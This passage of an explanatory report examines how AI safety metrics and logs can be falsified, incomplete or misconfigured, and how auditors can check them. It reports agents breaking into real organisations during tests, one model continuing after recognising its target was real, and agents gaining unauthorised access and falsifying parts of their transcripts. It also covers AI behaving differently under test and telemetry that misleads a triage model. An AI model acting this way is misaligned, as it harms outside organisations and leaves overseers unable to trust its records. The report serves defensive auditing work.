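These percentages are differences between logarithms, so the 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%. When Karplus and colleagues repeated the analysis with an invented deadline in July 2015, neither instrument showed a significant fall.

The difference between regions is suspicious, because the plants reported the largest improvement where the new limit was strictest, even though the satellite detected none there. A smaller improvement in the satellite data than in the smokestack data isn't suspicious in itself, since the satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby.

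This is still weaker evidence of falsification than it looks. Only some of the 35 isolated plants were in the strict regions, and such a small sample could hide a real decline. The monitors there also showed compliance with the new limit in only about half of the hours after the deadline, so the plants cannot all have been reporting whatever the rules required. Karplus and colleagues call for closer scrutiny of the data and of how plants monitor their emissions, but don't accuse particular plants.

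### When the stations became automatic

Later, China automated its monitoring stations, which made it harder for local officials to influence the readings. Cities made the change on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues used these dates to make 654 comparisons of reported PM10 just before and just after automation. Reported concentrations immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

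The cities automated on different dates, which makes it much less likely that a dust storm or a change in the economy in a particular week explains the rise. According to the American Economic Association, the average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average after automation. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of cities, and 33 of these increases were statistically significant, which suggests that manipulation was widespread.

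A better sensor could also raise the reading even if nobody had cheated. Staggered dates don't rule this out, because every station would have received its new sensor on the day it switched. Running both instruments side by side helps to show whether the sensor or cheating explains the jump, as it does with a new monitor. If the two agree while outsiders supervise the old one, the sensor did not cause the jump.

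### What carries over to AI metrics

These studies show that self-reported data can become unreliable when a reward depends on a threshold. An AI operator that has promised to keep its flag rate below 0.30%, and computes the rate itself, has a similar incentive to misreport. None of the studies used data from AI systems, so they do not estimate how often AI operators falsify safety metrics.

A comparable study of AI metrics would need far more data than operators usually publish. Ghanem and Zhang had up to ten years of daily values for each city, or about 3,650 values. An operator that publishes a quarterly rate produces only 40 values in ten years, which is too few for a threshold test. An auditor with access to daily rates, or to the rate for each machine, could run such a test.

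The threshold test is also less conclusive for software. A city can't hold its air quality at an exact value, but an operator can program an agent to stop for the day after its 299th flag. The daily counts would then have a sharp break at 300 even though every record was true. An auditor would have to check for such a rule before drawing conclusions from a break.

Tool calls also have no independent measurement comparable to satellite data. The nearest equivalents are the gateway and proxy records described earlier, and the operator often controls those too.

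The designs of these studies are still useful. An auditor can compare a metric that affects the operator's reputation with an unwatched metric from the same logs, as Ghanem and Zhang compared PM10 with the two gases. An operator that introduces an independent recorder can move its teams to it on different dates, as happened with the Chinese stations, and look for a jump in the flag rate at each switch.

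### Random signals that expose replayed data

An attacker can hide tampering at a factory or power plant by recording the sensors during normal operation and playing the recording back during the attack. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) compares this to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in. If the plant normally runs in a steady state, the recording has the same statistics as live data, so consistency and pattern tests may find nothing wrong.

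The defence is to disturb the plant slightly and at random. Suppose a controller keeps a tank at 60 degrees and adds or subtracts a small random amount of heater power every second. The real temperature will respond in a way the controller can predict. A recording from yesterday reflects yesterday's random changes, so it won't match the prediction.

The detector adds up the squared prediction errors over the last w readings, each divided by its normal variance, and raises an alarm if the sum is too large. As a simplified example, suppose that a replay doubles the variance of the errors, that the errors are independent, and that the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%:

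| Readings in the sum | Average on honest data | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 | About 52% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.5 | About 96% |

A longer window therefore detects replays more reliably but more slowly. A stronger random signal would also help, but it would disturb the plant more.

The method depends on the attacker not learning the random signal. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) considers an attacker who can also read the commands that the controller sends to the plant. By comparing commands with sensor readings, this attacker can learn how the plant responds. They can then separate the random part of each command from the rest and add its expected effect to the old recording. The paper proves that the detector can't catch an attacker who estimates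 the signal exactly, and proposes using several random signals to make the estimation harder.

An operator of AI agents could use the same idea to check whether a machine is sending old telemetry. Every minute, a separate system could ask the harness to run a random number of harmless commands, from zero to nine. The chance that yesterday's recording would match the requested numbers for ten minutes in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But someone who controls the harness can see the requests and add matching entries to an old log. They can also log every requested command correctly and still omit the 14:07 command. The method exposes simple replays, including accidental ones from a stuck buffer, but it doesn't show that live telemetry is true.

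### Seeded events

A seeded event is a test event with a known correct result that a tester puts into the pipeline to check whether it is recorded and counted. For example, the tester might run 50 commands that the monitor should flag, each opening a decoy password file. If 45 of them appear in the final count of flagged calls, the estimated capture rate is 90%. With only 50 events, the 95% interval is fairly wide, from about 79% to 96%.

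If all 50 seeds appear, the true capture rate could still be as low as about 94%, at 95% confidence. To establish a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence level, a tester needs roughly 300 seeds with no misses.

Seeded events test the whole path from the event to the number, so they can reveal the lost records in case A and the false labels that reconciliation misses in case B. In both cases, only 150 of the 250 flagged calls, or 60%, reach the count. If seeds are lost or mislabeled at the same rate as real events, about 30 of 50 will be counted, with an interval of 46% to 72% for the share counted. Dividing the published 150 flags by 60% gives an estimate of 250 flagged calls, and dividing by the ends of the interval gives a range of 207 to 325.

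The tester can also look for the seeds at each stage to find out where they went missing:

| Stage | Seeds found |
|---|---|
| Commands that ran in the sandbox | 50 |
| Entries in the central log | 48 |
| Entries with the label "flagged" | 46 |
| Flags in the published count | 45 |

Here transport lost two seeds, the monitor or a later change gave two the wrong label, and a filter removed one. Researchers at Datadog in effect ran a small test of this kind when they changed settings in Copilot Studio and looked for the log entries.

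The estimate is valid only if the pipeline treats seeds as it treats real events. If the seeds come from an account called "test", the filter for test traffic may remove all of them, and the capture rate will look far too low. An overestimate is more dangerous, and an insider who recognises the seeds can cause one by deleting only real flags, so that the capture rate looks perfect.

Seeds can also be too easy. If every seed openly reads a password file while real agents hide such commands inside scripts, the test will overestimate how many real events the monitor flags. Seeds that run on a quiet machine at night won't reveal losses under heavy load. Records of past incidents, with the names, files and times changed, are a good source of realistic seeds.

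The log's operator shouldn't know which events are seeds until after publishing the metric. The tester can give an outside party a hash of the seed list beforehand and reveal the list afterwards, which proves that nobody chose the seeds after seeing the result. The operator then has to subtract the seeds from the metric, because fifty seeds on a day with 250 real flags would otherwise raise the flag rate from 0.25% to 0.30%.

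Seeds measure systematic losses. If someone deletes one embarrassing record by hand, all 50 seeds will probably still reach the count. Seeds also cover only the routes that the tester used, so a test with shell commands gives no information about an agent's emails.

### False alarms when manipulation is rare

A test can look accurate even when most of its alarms are false. If 10 of 1,000 monthly reports are manipulated, a test that detects 80% of manipulated reports and flags 5% of honest ones would raise, on average, 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

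| | Manipulated reports | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 990 |
| Alarms | 8 | About 50 |

Only 8 of the 58 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. An auditor who treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse about 50 honest operators.

Running more tests makes this worse if a single alarm is enough for an accusation. With five independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest report has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Requiring two tests to agree has the opposite effect. If a second, independent test has the same error rates, both will raise an alarm on about 6.4 manipulated reports and 2.5 honest ones, so about 72% of double alarms are correct. In practice, two tests are rarely independent. For example, an innocent change such as a new monitor could trigger both alarms by causing a jump in the flag rate and a change in its variance.

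The Chinese threshold results are more convincing because manipulation there appears to have been common. The test flagged 61 cities and passed 50. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest cities, then at most about 53 cities were honest, and at most about three of the 61 flagged cities were false alarms.

An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation. The auditor can ask for the source records from the suspicious period, have people re-examine a random sample of calls, and ask the operator whether a rule, a software update or a new monitor explains the pattern. It helps to write down the innocent explanations and the evidence that would confirm each one before hearing the operator's answer.

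Operators may use a language model to sort through the alarms, but text inside telemetry, such as a tool's output or an agent's comments, can mislead the model. The statistical tests should therefore run in ordinary code that reads only numbers and identifiers. The operator should pass free text to the model separately, marked as untrusted evidence. The marking may not always work, so the model should not be able to change a label or close an alarm. It should also have to cite the entries behind each conclusion, so that a person or program can check them against an independent record. The operator can test this arrangement with seeded events too, by adding a false excuse to some of them and counting how often the model accepts it.

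## What remains when the source system is compromised or misconfigured

If the source system or its surroundings are faulty, a log can be complete, unaltered and consistent with a second record, and still misrepresent how safely an agent behaves.

A source system is compromised when the agent or an intruder controls the machine that records commands. That machine could report a harmless command in place of the real 14:07 command, and every later step would preserve the false entry. A misconfigured source system records accurately, but its set-up differs from its documentation. For example, an operator might publish a flag rate for agents "without internet access" when the machines were online. An agent can also behave differently while somebody measures it. The entries and the documentation are then correct, but the flag rate doesn't apply to the agent's ordinary work.

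A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others. For example, a recorder on a separate machine can expose a compromised source, but it would record a misconfigured test accurately without revealing the mistake.

### Offline tests that were online

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the test machines online.

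The transcripts contained evidence of the incidents, some of it since April. Anthropic began looking for it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and identified all three incidents by the next day. If Anthropic had published an incident count for April in May or June, the count would have been too low.

A reader of these transcripts could easily have missed the break-ins, because an attack on a real company looks much like an attack on a fictional one. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. A monitor that assumed the environment was closed would have labelled the attack "passed", which would have been correct if the assumption were true. A misconfigured environment can therefore lead to wrong labels.

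Random checks would probably have missed the break-ins too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. An auditor would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single attempt to open a web page from one of the affected machines before the exercise began would have exposed the open connection.

The six runs are only the ones in which a model broke into a real organisation. If other runs also had internet access, their results are doubtful even though they did no harm. A model might have solved more exercises by looking up hints online, or fewer because it wasted time on the wrong targets.

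### Measuring and logging the setting

The instructions to the models recorded what Anthropic intended, which was different from what the machines could reach. An operator can avoid relying on such descriptions by measuring the setting and logging the result with each run:

1. Before the run, a small program inside the test environment tries to contact an outside server that the operator controls. It uses every route open to the agent, such as a direct connection, the browser and the software installer.
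2. The program logs each result in the same tamper-evident log as the run, with the time and a hash of the configuration files.
3. The outside server keeps its own list of the attempts that reached it. If the program logged "blocked" but the server received the attempt, the program's result is wrong.
4. The program repeats the attempts during and after the run, because somebody may change a setting halfway through.
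5. If an attempt succeeds when it should fail, the software stops the run and marks its results as invalid.

The same approach works for other settings that affect a safety metric. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models, because it wanted to know what the models could do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the released products would attempt such an attack. An operator that publishes a rate "with safeguards on" should log evidence that they were on, for example by sending a seeded event that the safeguards should block.

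A hash of the configuration files is weaker evidence that a machine is offline than an actual attempt to connect. A matching hash shows that the files were the intended ones, but the machine can still be online because of a setting elsewhere in the network.

Attempts to connect have limits too, since they cover only the routes their author thought of. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's controls blocked a direct connection, but the agents reached the internet through an internal service they were allowed to use for installing software. A program that tried only the direct route would have recorded the environment as closed. The operator therefore also needs a record of the traffic that leaves its network by any route.

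### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face disclosure

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives these dates for July 2026 and the weeks before:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to an internal service, and took the service offline |
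| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate unexpected behaviour by its models |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that connected its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident |

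OpenAI had relevant records before it understood them. The first alert came 23 days before the company made the connection, and in late May an internal team had already noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. For an incident count, how staff classified the activity mattered more than whether it was logged. On 27 June they treated it as part of a test, so a count of serious incidents that day would probably have excluded it.

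Hugging Face's disclosure also came three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' outside storage account. This match between the two companies' records is strong evidence because the agents could have faked it only by falsifying both sets of records consistently.

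### What outside investigators could establish

Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They depended on OpenAI for their data, which became much more complete as the work went on.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet known |
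| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody could have counted more than 285 agents in them, but the fuller set led to an estimate that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, all on a small scale. They found no large or subtle falsification but could not rule it out.

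The investigators estimated how complete the transcripts were by checking them against messages the agents had left for each other on an internal service. OpenAI supplied a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the service. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found six. On the third visit, with a new sample, the investigators traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely writer.

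This reconciliation ran in one direction, from the message store to the transcripts. With 93 matches out of 100, the 95% interval for the share of messages with a matching action is 86% to 97%, which fits the investigators' estimate of a little over 90%. They also concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the message activity. That conclusion is slightly stronger than 99 matches out of 100 can support, because the lower end of the 95% interval is 94.6%.

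The test could not detect an agent that never used the message store. OpenAI had selected the larger set by searching for transcripts that mentioned the store, so such an agent would be missing from both records. The agents also communicated elsewhere, although the investigators believe most messages went through this store.

OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held the originals, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators thought this unlikely because the attempts they saw had failed. If an outside party had held a checkpoint of the store from 13 July, it would have been possible to check whether anyone changed the earlier messages after that date.

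Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others had gaps because the agent's machine had reset to an earlier state and lost the recent entries. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap. When the agent that wrote them came across them later, it did not remember sending them, according to its reasoning.

### Rebuilding the times of events

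The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those timestamps in the time available, so the investigators worked them out from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example when it checked the date on its computer.

Suppose an agent saw that it was 14:00 at action 100 and 14:20 at action 140. The method spreads the 40 steps evenly over the 20 minutes, which puts action 114 at 14:07. But if the first step was a 15-minute wait, the other 39 took five minutes in total, and action 114 happened at about 14:17.

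To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without them. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

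This is accurate enough for an hourly activity chart, but it may not show which of two agents did something first. One event appeared to happen before the message store was in use, and the investigators suspect that they misdated or misclassified it.

### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended or how well OpenAI had investigated it. The period excluded the agents' conduct in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

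OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about the text.

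The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. A model from another company would have been more independent, though it could have been just as easily misled.

None of this suggests that OpenAI hid evidence. The investigators proposed a broader dataset before the second visit, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing one because assembling the rest would have taken substantial extra time. It supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, which made the final report far better. But the investigation covered only 18 days and one target, so readers cannot use it to determine how many incidents OpenAI's agents caused in 2026.

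### The gap between an event and its protected record

Even a machine that has not been compromised needs time to protect what it records. Researchers have studied this delay in operating system logs, which can record every system call (a program's request to open a file, start another program or use the network, for example). An intruder who gains root access, or full control of the operating system, can delete the entries that recorded the break-in.

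Log tampering seems to be common, although the best-known figure is doubtful. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident-response specialists had come across tampered logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) says analysts found tampering in 72% of investigations, which is a much stronger claim.

The intruder has to alter the entries before they reach safe storage. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* calls the delay between a system call and its log entry the tamper window. Ahmad and colleagues explain that audit systems usually collect entries in memory and send them to safe storage in blocks, often after tens of seconds, but an attacker can alter them within a few hundred milliseconds. If the 14:07 command gave an intruder root access, its entry could still have been in memory when the intruder gained that access.

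Sending each entry as soon as it is produced would be too slow. On the fastest connection that Ahmad and colleagues measured, storing a single 512-byte block took 19.4 microseconds. A busy machine that produces 200,000 entries a second would need 3.9 seconds to store one second's entries. Storing the same entries in batches of 2,000 would take about 0.05 seconds.

In CUSTOS, an enclave (a protected part of the processor) adds each log entry to a running hash as soon as the operating system creates it. Hashing is fast but signing is slow, so the enclave produces a signature only when another machine requests proof. The prototype handled more than a million entries a second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier enclave-based design on the same hardware, and slowed demanding programs by 2% to 7%. The computers in a network audit each other at random intervals, so if an intruder deletes entries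 from one, that computer will probably fail its next audit. Investigators can recover the deleted entries only if another machine has a copy.

HardLog prevents deletion by sending log entries to a separate device that blocks overwriting. It delays critical events, such as starting a program or changing permissions, until the device has stored their entries. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. If the agent starts a new program to read the password file, HardLog stores the entry before the program runs, but if a script that is already running opens the file, the entry is exposed for up to 15 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues considered that too short for an attack, but later researchers needed about five milliseconds to tamper with a log on their own machine. HardLog slowed ordinary applications by 6.3% on average.

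Nitro, the system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, needs no special hardware. Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, it replaces its key after every entry, but it computes the authentication code inside the operating system while the program waits, so an intruder has less time to act before the entry is protected. Under deliberately extreme load, Nitro lost almost no entries, while the other systems tested lost 31% to 98%. Nitro's own developers ran these tests, but the results show that a log can have excellent protection against tampering and still lack most of its entries.

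This kind of protection also causes false alarms. If a machine crashes before saving its latest hash, the log fails verification just as it would after an attack. Ahmad and colleagues count avoiding these false alarms as an advantage of their device, which keeps the entries safe and so doesn't have to detect whether someone changed them.

All three designs protect only what the machine recorded before the intruder took over. Ahmad and colleagues assume that the machine was honest and correctly configured until then, and they disregard every later entry. Suppose an intruder gains control at 15:00, when the log holds 62,500 entries, 160 of them flagged. The operator can publish a rate of 160 / 62,500, or 0.26%, for the day up to 15:00. If it includes the day's remaining 37,500 calls, it can only place the full-day rate between 0.16% and 37.7%.

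The operator seldom knows exactly when the takeover happened, so it should use the earliest plausible date. For example, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, but the company says the agents first gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June. A cautious analyst would treat that service's records as doubtful from 26 June onwards.

The intruder in these studies starts with few permissions and has to gain root access, which leaves traces. But an operator may give an AI agent root access to its own test machine from the start, so that it can install software. There is then no period before the takeover when the machine's records can be trusted, and nothing the machine records about itself has this protection. The operator needs a recorder that the agent's machine doesn't control.

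### Systems that behave differently under test

The best-known example of behaviour that changed under measurement is that of Volkswagen, which from 2009 sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limits for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road.

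The laboratory's instruments were accurate and nobody had to falsify their output, so hash chains, witnesses and a second laboratory would all have confirmed the same misleading result.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so neither the portable instruments nor road driving in general could explain the Volkswagens' high readings. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used for it.

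An AI agent's behaviour can also depend on whether it believes it is in a test. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models attacked real systems largely because they believed the systems were part of an exercise. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

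Test results can err in either direction, so no fixed correction can turn them into a rate of misbehavior in ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars polluted less under test than on the road. An AI agent may likewise behave better in a test if it is optimizing to pass, but it may behave worse if it treats the scenario as unreal.

An operator can check whether an agent behaves differently in tests by measuring the same kind of work in both settings. Suppose the agent makes 20,000 calls at work and 20,000 calls on copies of the same tasks in a test. The monitor flags 50 of the calls at work and 20 of those in the test. If the calls are independent, a difference of 30 is about 3.6 times what chance would typically produce, so the agent's behaviour probably changed with the setting. The comparison fails if the agent can distinguish the copies from real work in a way the operator overlooked, or if the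 tasks differ in difficulty.

### Remedies and what they still assume

Each of the following remedies moves trust to another component, person or organisation, and readers of a safety metric have to judge whether that trust is justified.

| Remedy | What it can expose | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A recorder outside the agent's machine | False or missing entries from that machine | The agent cannot reach the recorder, and its actions cannot bypass it |
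| Separate administrators | Changes that one team makes alone | The teams do not collude or share accounts |
| Measured configuration | A setting that differs from its description | The checks cover every route, and nothing changes between them |
| Records of affected third parties | Actions that reach other organisations' systems | The third party keeps useful logs, notices the event and shares what it knows |
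| Sensors of a different physical kind | Activity that the machine does not log | The activity is large enough to measure, and nobody interferes with the sensor |

The recorder can be placed outside the machine, as it was with Dai and colleagues' ledger. However, *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* argues that sending logs to a remote system may only move the problem to another place in the network.

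The objection in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) is fair, since somebody has to protect the remote system too. But a machine that only receives and stores entries can run much less software than one on which an agent works, so an attacker has fewer ways in. The location of the machine also matters. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a whole group of connected machines, and they could have reached a recorder on any of them.

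A remote recorder also has to observe events directly. If it only stores what the agent's machine sends, a compromised machine can send it false entries from the start.

If one team runs the agents and another runs the recorder, a single dishonest or careless employee can't alter both. The teams also need separate passwords and sign-in systems, or an intruder who takes over one team's accounts can use them on the other team's machines. Shared credentials also make it harder to tell who acted. Many of OpenAI's test environments used the same credential for the internal software service, and the company removed it from new ones after the break-in of early July. Two teams in one company still answer to the same managers, so outsiders have more reason to trust a recorder that another organisation runs.

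The connection attempts described above would have revealed Anthropic's open machines, but such a test is reliable only if the program that runs it records the results accurately. An agent with root access could make that program log "blocked" every time. In that case, the outside server's list is better evidence, and the operator should keep it where the agent has no access.

**Records of affected third parties.** Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in OpenAI's incident, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed theirs. A count based on victims' reports would therefore have included OpenAI's incident but missed at least two of the three that Anthropic found.

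A third party may also notice an event without knowing who caused it. One Claude model uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. PyPI had a record of the event that Anthropic didn't control, but nobody connected it with a safety test until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts. Operators could make such connections easier by publishing the network addresses of their test machines, so that other organisations can search their own logs for those addresses.

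**Sensors of a different physical kind.** The portable instruments on the Volkswagens measured the exhaust gas directly, without relying on the car's computer. An electricity meter can do something similar for a server. Suppose the server uses 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load, and its log contains no activity between 02:00 and 04:00. A separate meter should then show about 6 kilowatt-hours for those two hours. If it shows 20, the server was working at full load throughout.

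A device that copies the traffic on a network cable can also detect data leaving a machine that is supposed to be offline, whatever the machine's own log contains. These sensors show that something happened but seldom what it was. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, and a command that reads one password file uses too little electricity to show up on a meter.

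## What laws and standards require of the records

Most of the protections described so far are voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to log what their AI systems do, but it doesn't mention hash chains, witnesses or second recorders.

### The EU AI Act

The logging duties cover high-risk systems. These are AI systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and police work, and AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

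Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

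These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | By 2 August 2028, through separate machinery rules |
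| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems is broad. If a company sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. For some products, the Commission can also limit the logging duties where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

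The coding agent in the example is normally not a high-risk system, so its operator would have no duty under these articles to log the 14:07 command. The Act also doesn't cover research and testing before a system's release, which excludes many of the test runs behind published safety metrics.

None of the three articles requires a log to be tamper-evident or requires anyone to check that it is complete, although Article 12 does define which events the system must be able to record. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That may help against intruders, but it doesn't cover an operator who alters its own log, because the operator isn't a third party.

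Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to record input data that led to no match. If one period of use covers thousands of searches, an auditor can count the matches but may not have the total number of searches needed to calculate a match rate.

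Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Read literally, this excludes logs that only a hosting company controls. Six months is also short for an investigation. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case obtained the car's computers more than five years after the crash.

### Standards still in draft

A company can follow a technical standard to show that its logs meet the Act. If the EU has officially listed the standard for this purpose, making it a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that the company complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

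The European draft standard for logging is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also called prEN 18229-1. According to its table of contents, the clauses on storage, retention and log protection all fit on one page, while the rules for remote biometric identification run over three. One page could include a requirement for tamper evidence, but it has little room to specify checkpoints, witnesses and reconciliation.

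CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date and lists the standard as not harmonised. Publication on that date would give companies about six months to apply the standard before the first logging duties begin.

prEN 18229-1 also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, this describes common logging capabilities and an information model, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage.

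Two internet drafts deal specifically with AI agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but its working groups adopt only some of them. One group has adopted AIMS, a draft on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Zhao quotes the AIMS requirement that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement applies only to people who choose to implement the draft, and it creates no legal duty.

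Zhao also found that AIMS requires an entry to name the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format. The draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing and expires on 19 February 2027 unless renewed. The records form a hash chain, while signatures and outside timestamps are optional. Sharif says the format maps directly to Article 12, but the draft wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, even though it appeared after the duty was postponed.

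The proposal's most useful idea is to record some actions before they happen. In a high-risk system, an entry with the authorisation decision must exist before an agent sends a message or writes to a database. The entry is therefore already there if the action crashes the machine or gives an intruder control of it. The format may produce two entries for one action, so anyone who computes a flag rate must avoid counting that action twice. Each entry can also name the component that wrote it. If that field is empty, readers are to assume that the agent did.

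### Older rules on protecting records

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific about protecting logs. It is mandatory for US federal systems and voluntary for most private companies. Its basic control, AU-9, requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert staff when it detects any of these. For high-impact systems, NIST also requires organisations to keep copies of the logs on a physically separate system and to protect the logs' integrity with cryptography. Write-once media and two-person approval for deletions are optional.

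Another control, AU-5, requires an alert when logging fails, which would help with a full buffer or a crashed collector but not with a command that bypasses the logger. AU-9 also does little about changes that the operator authorises.

US securities firms have faced the problem of self-kept records for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep many records for three or six years. From 1997 they could store these electronically only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, and firms can now choose between:

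- **Write-once storage**, as before.
- **A complete audit trail**, which records every change and deletion with its date and time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The firm must be able to recreate the original record.

A hash chain alone would not satisfy the audit-trail option, because it can't restore an original entry. Neither option requires an outside party to hold a checkpoint, so a firm that controls the audit-trail software could rewrite the record and its history together. The SEC relies on inspections and penalties instead. A senior officer or an outside party must also formally commit to handing over the records on request.

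Enforcement of the rule also shows why completeness needs separate attention. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million for failing to preserve business messages that employees had sent on personal phones and WhatsApp. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay a total of $1.1 billion for similar failures. These messages never reached the firms' archives, which may have protected everything they did receive. An AI agent that acts through an unlogged tool leaves the same kind of gap in the record.

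### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

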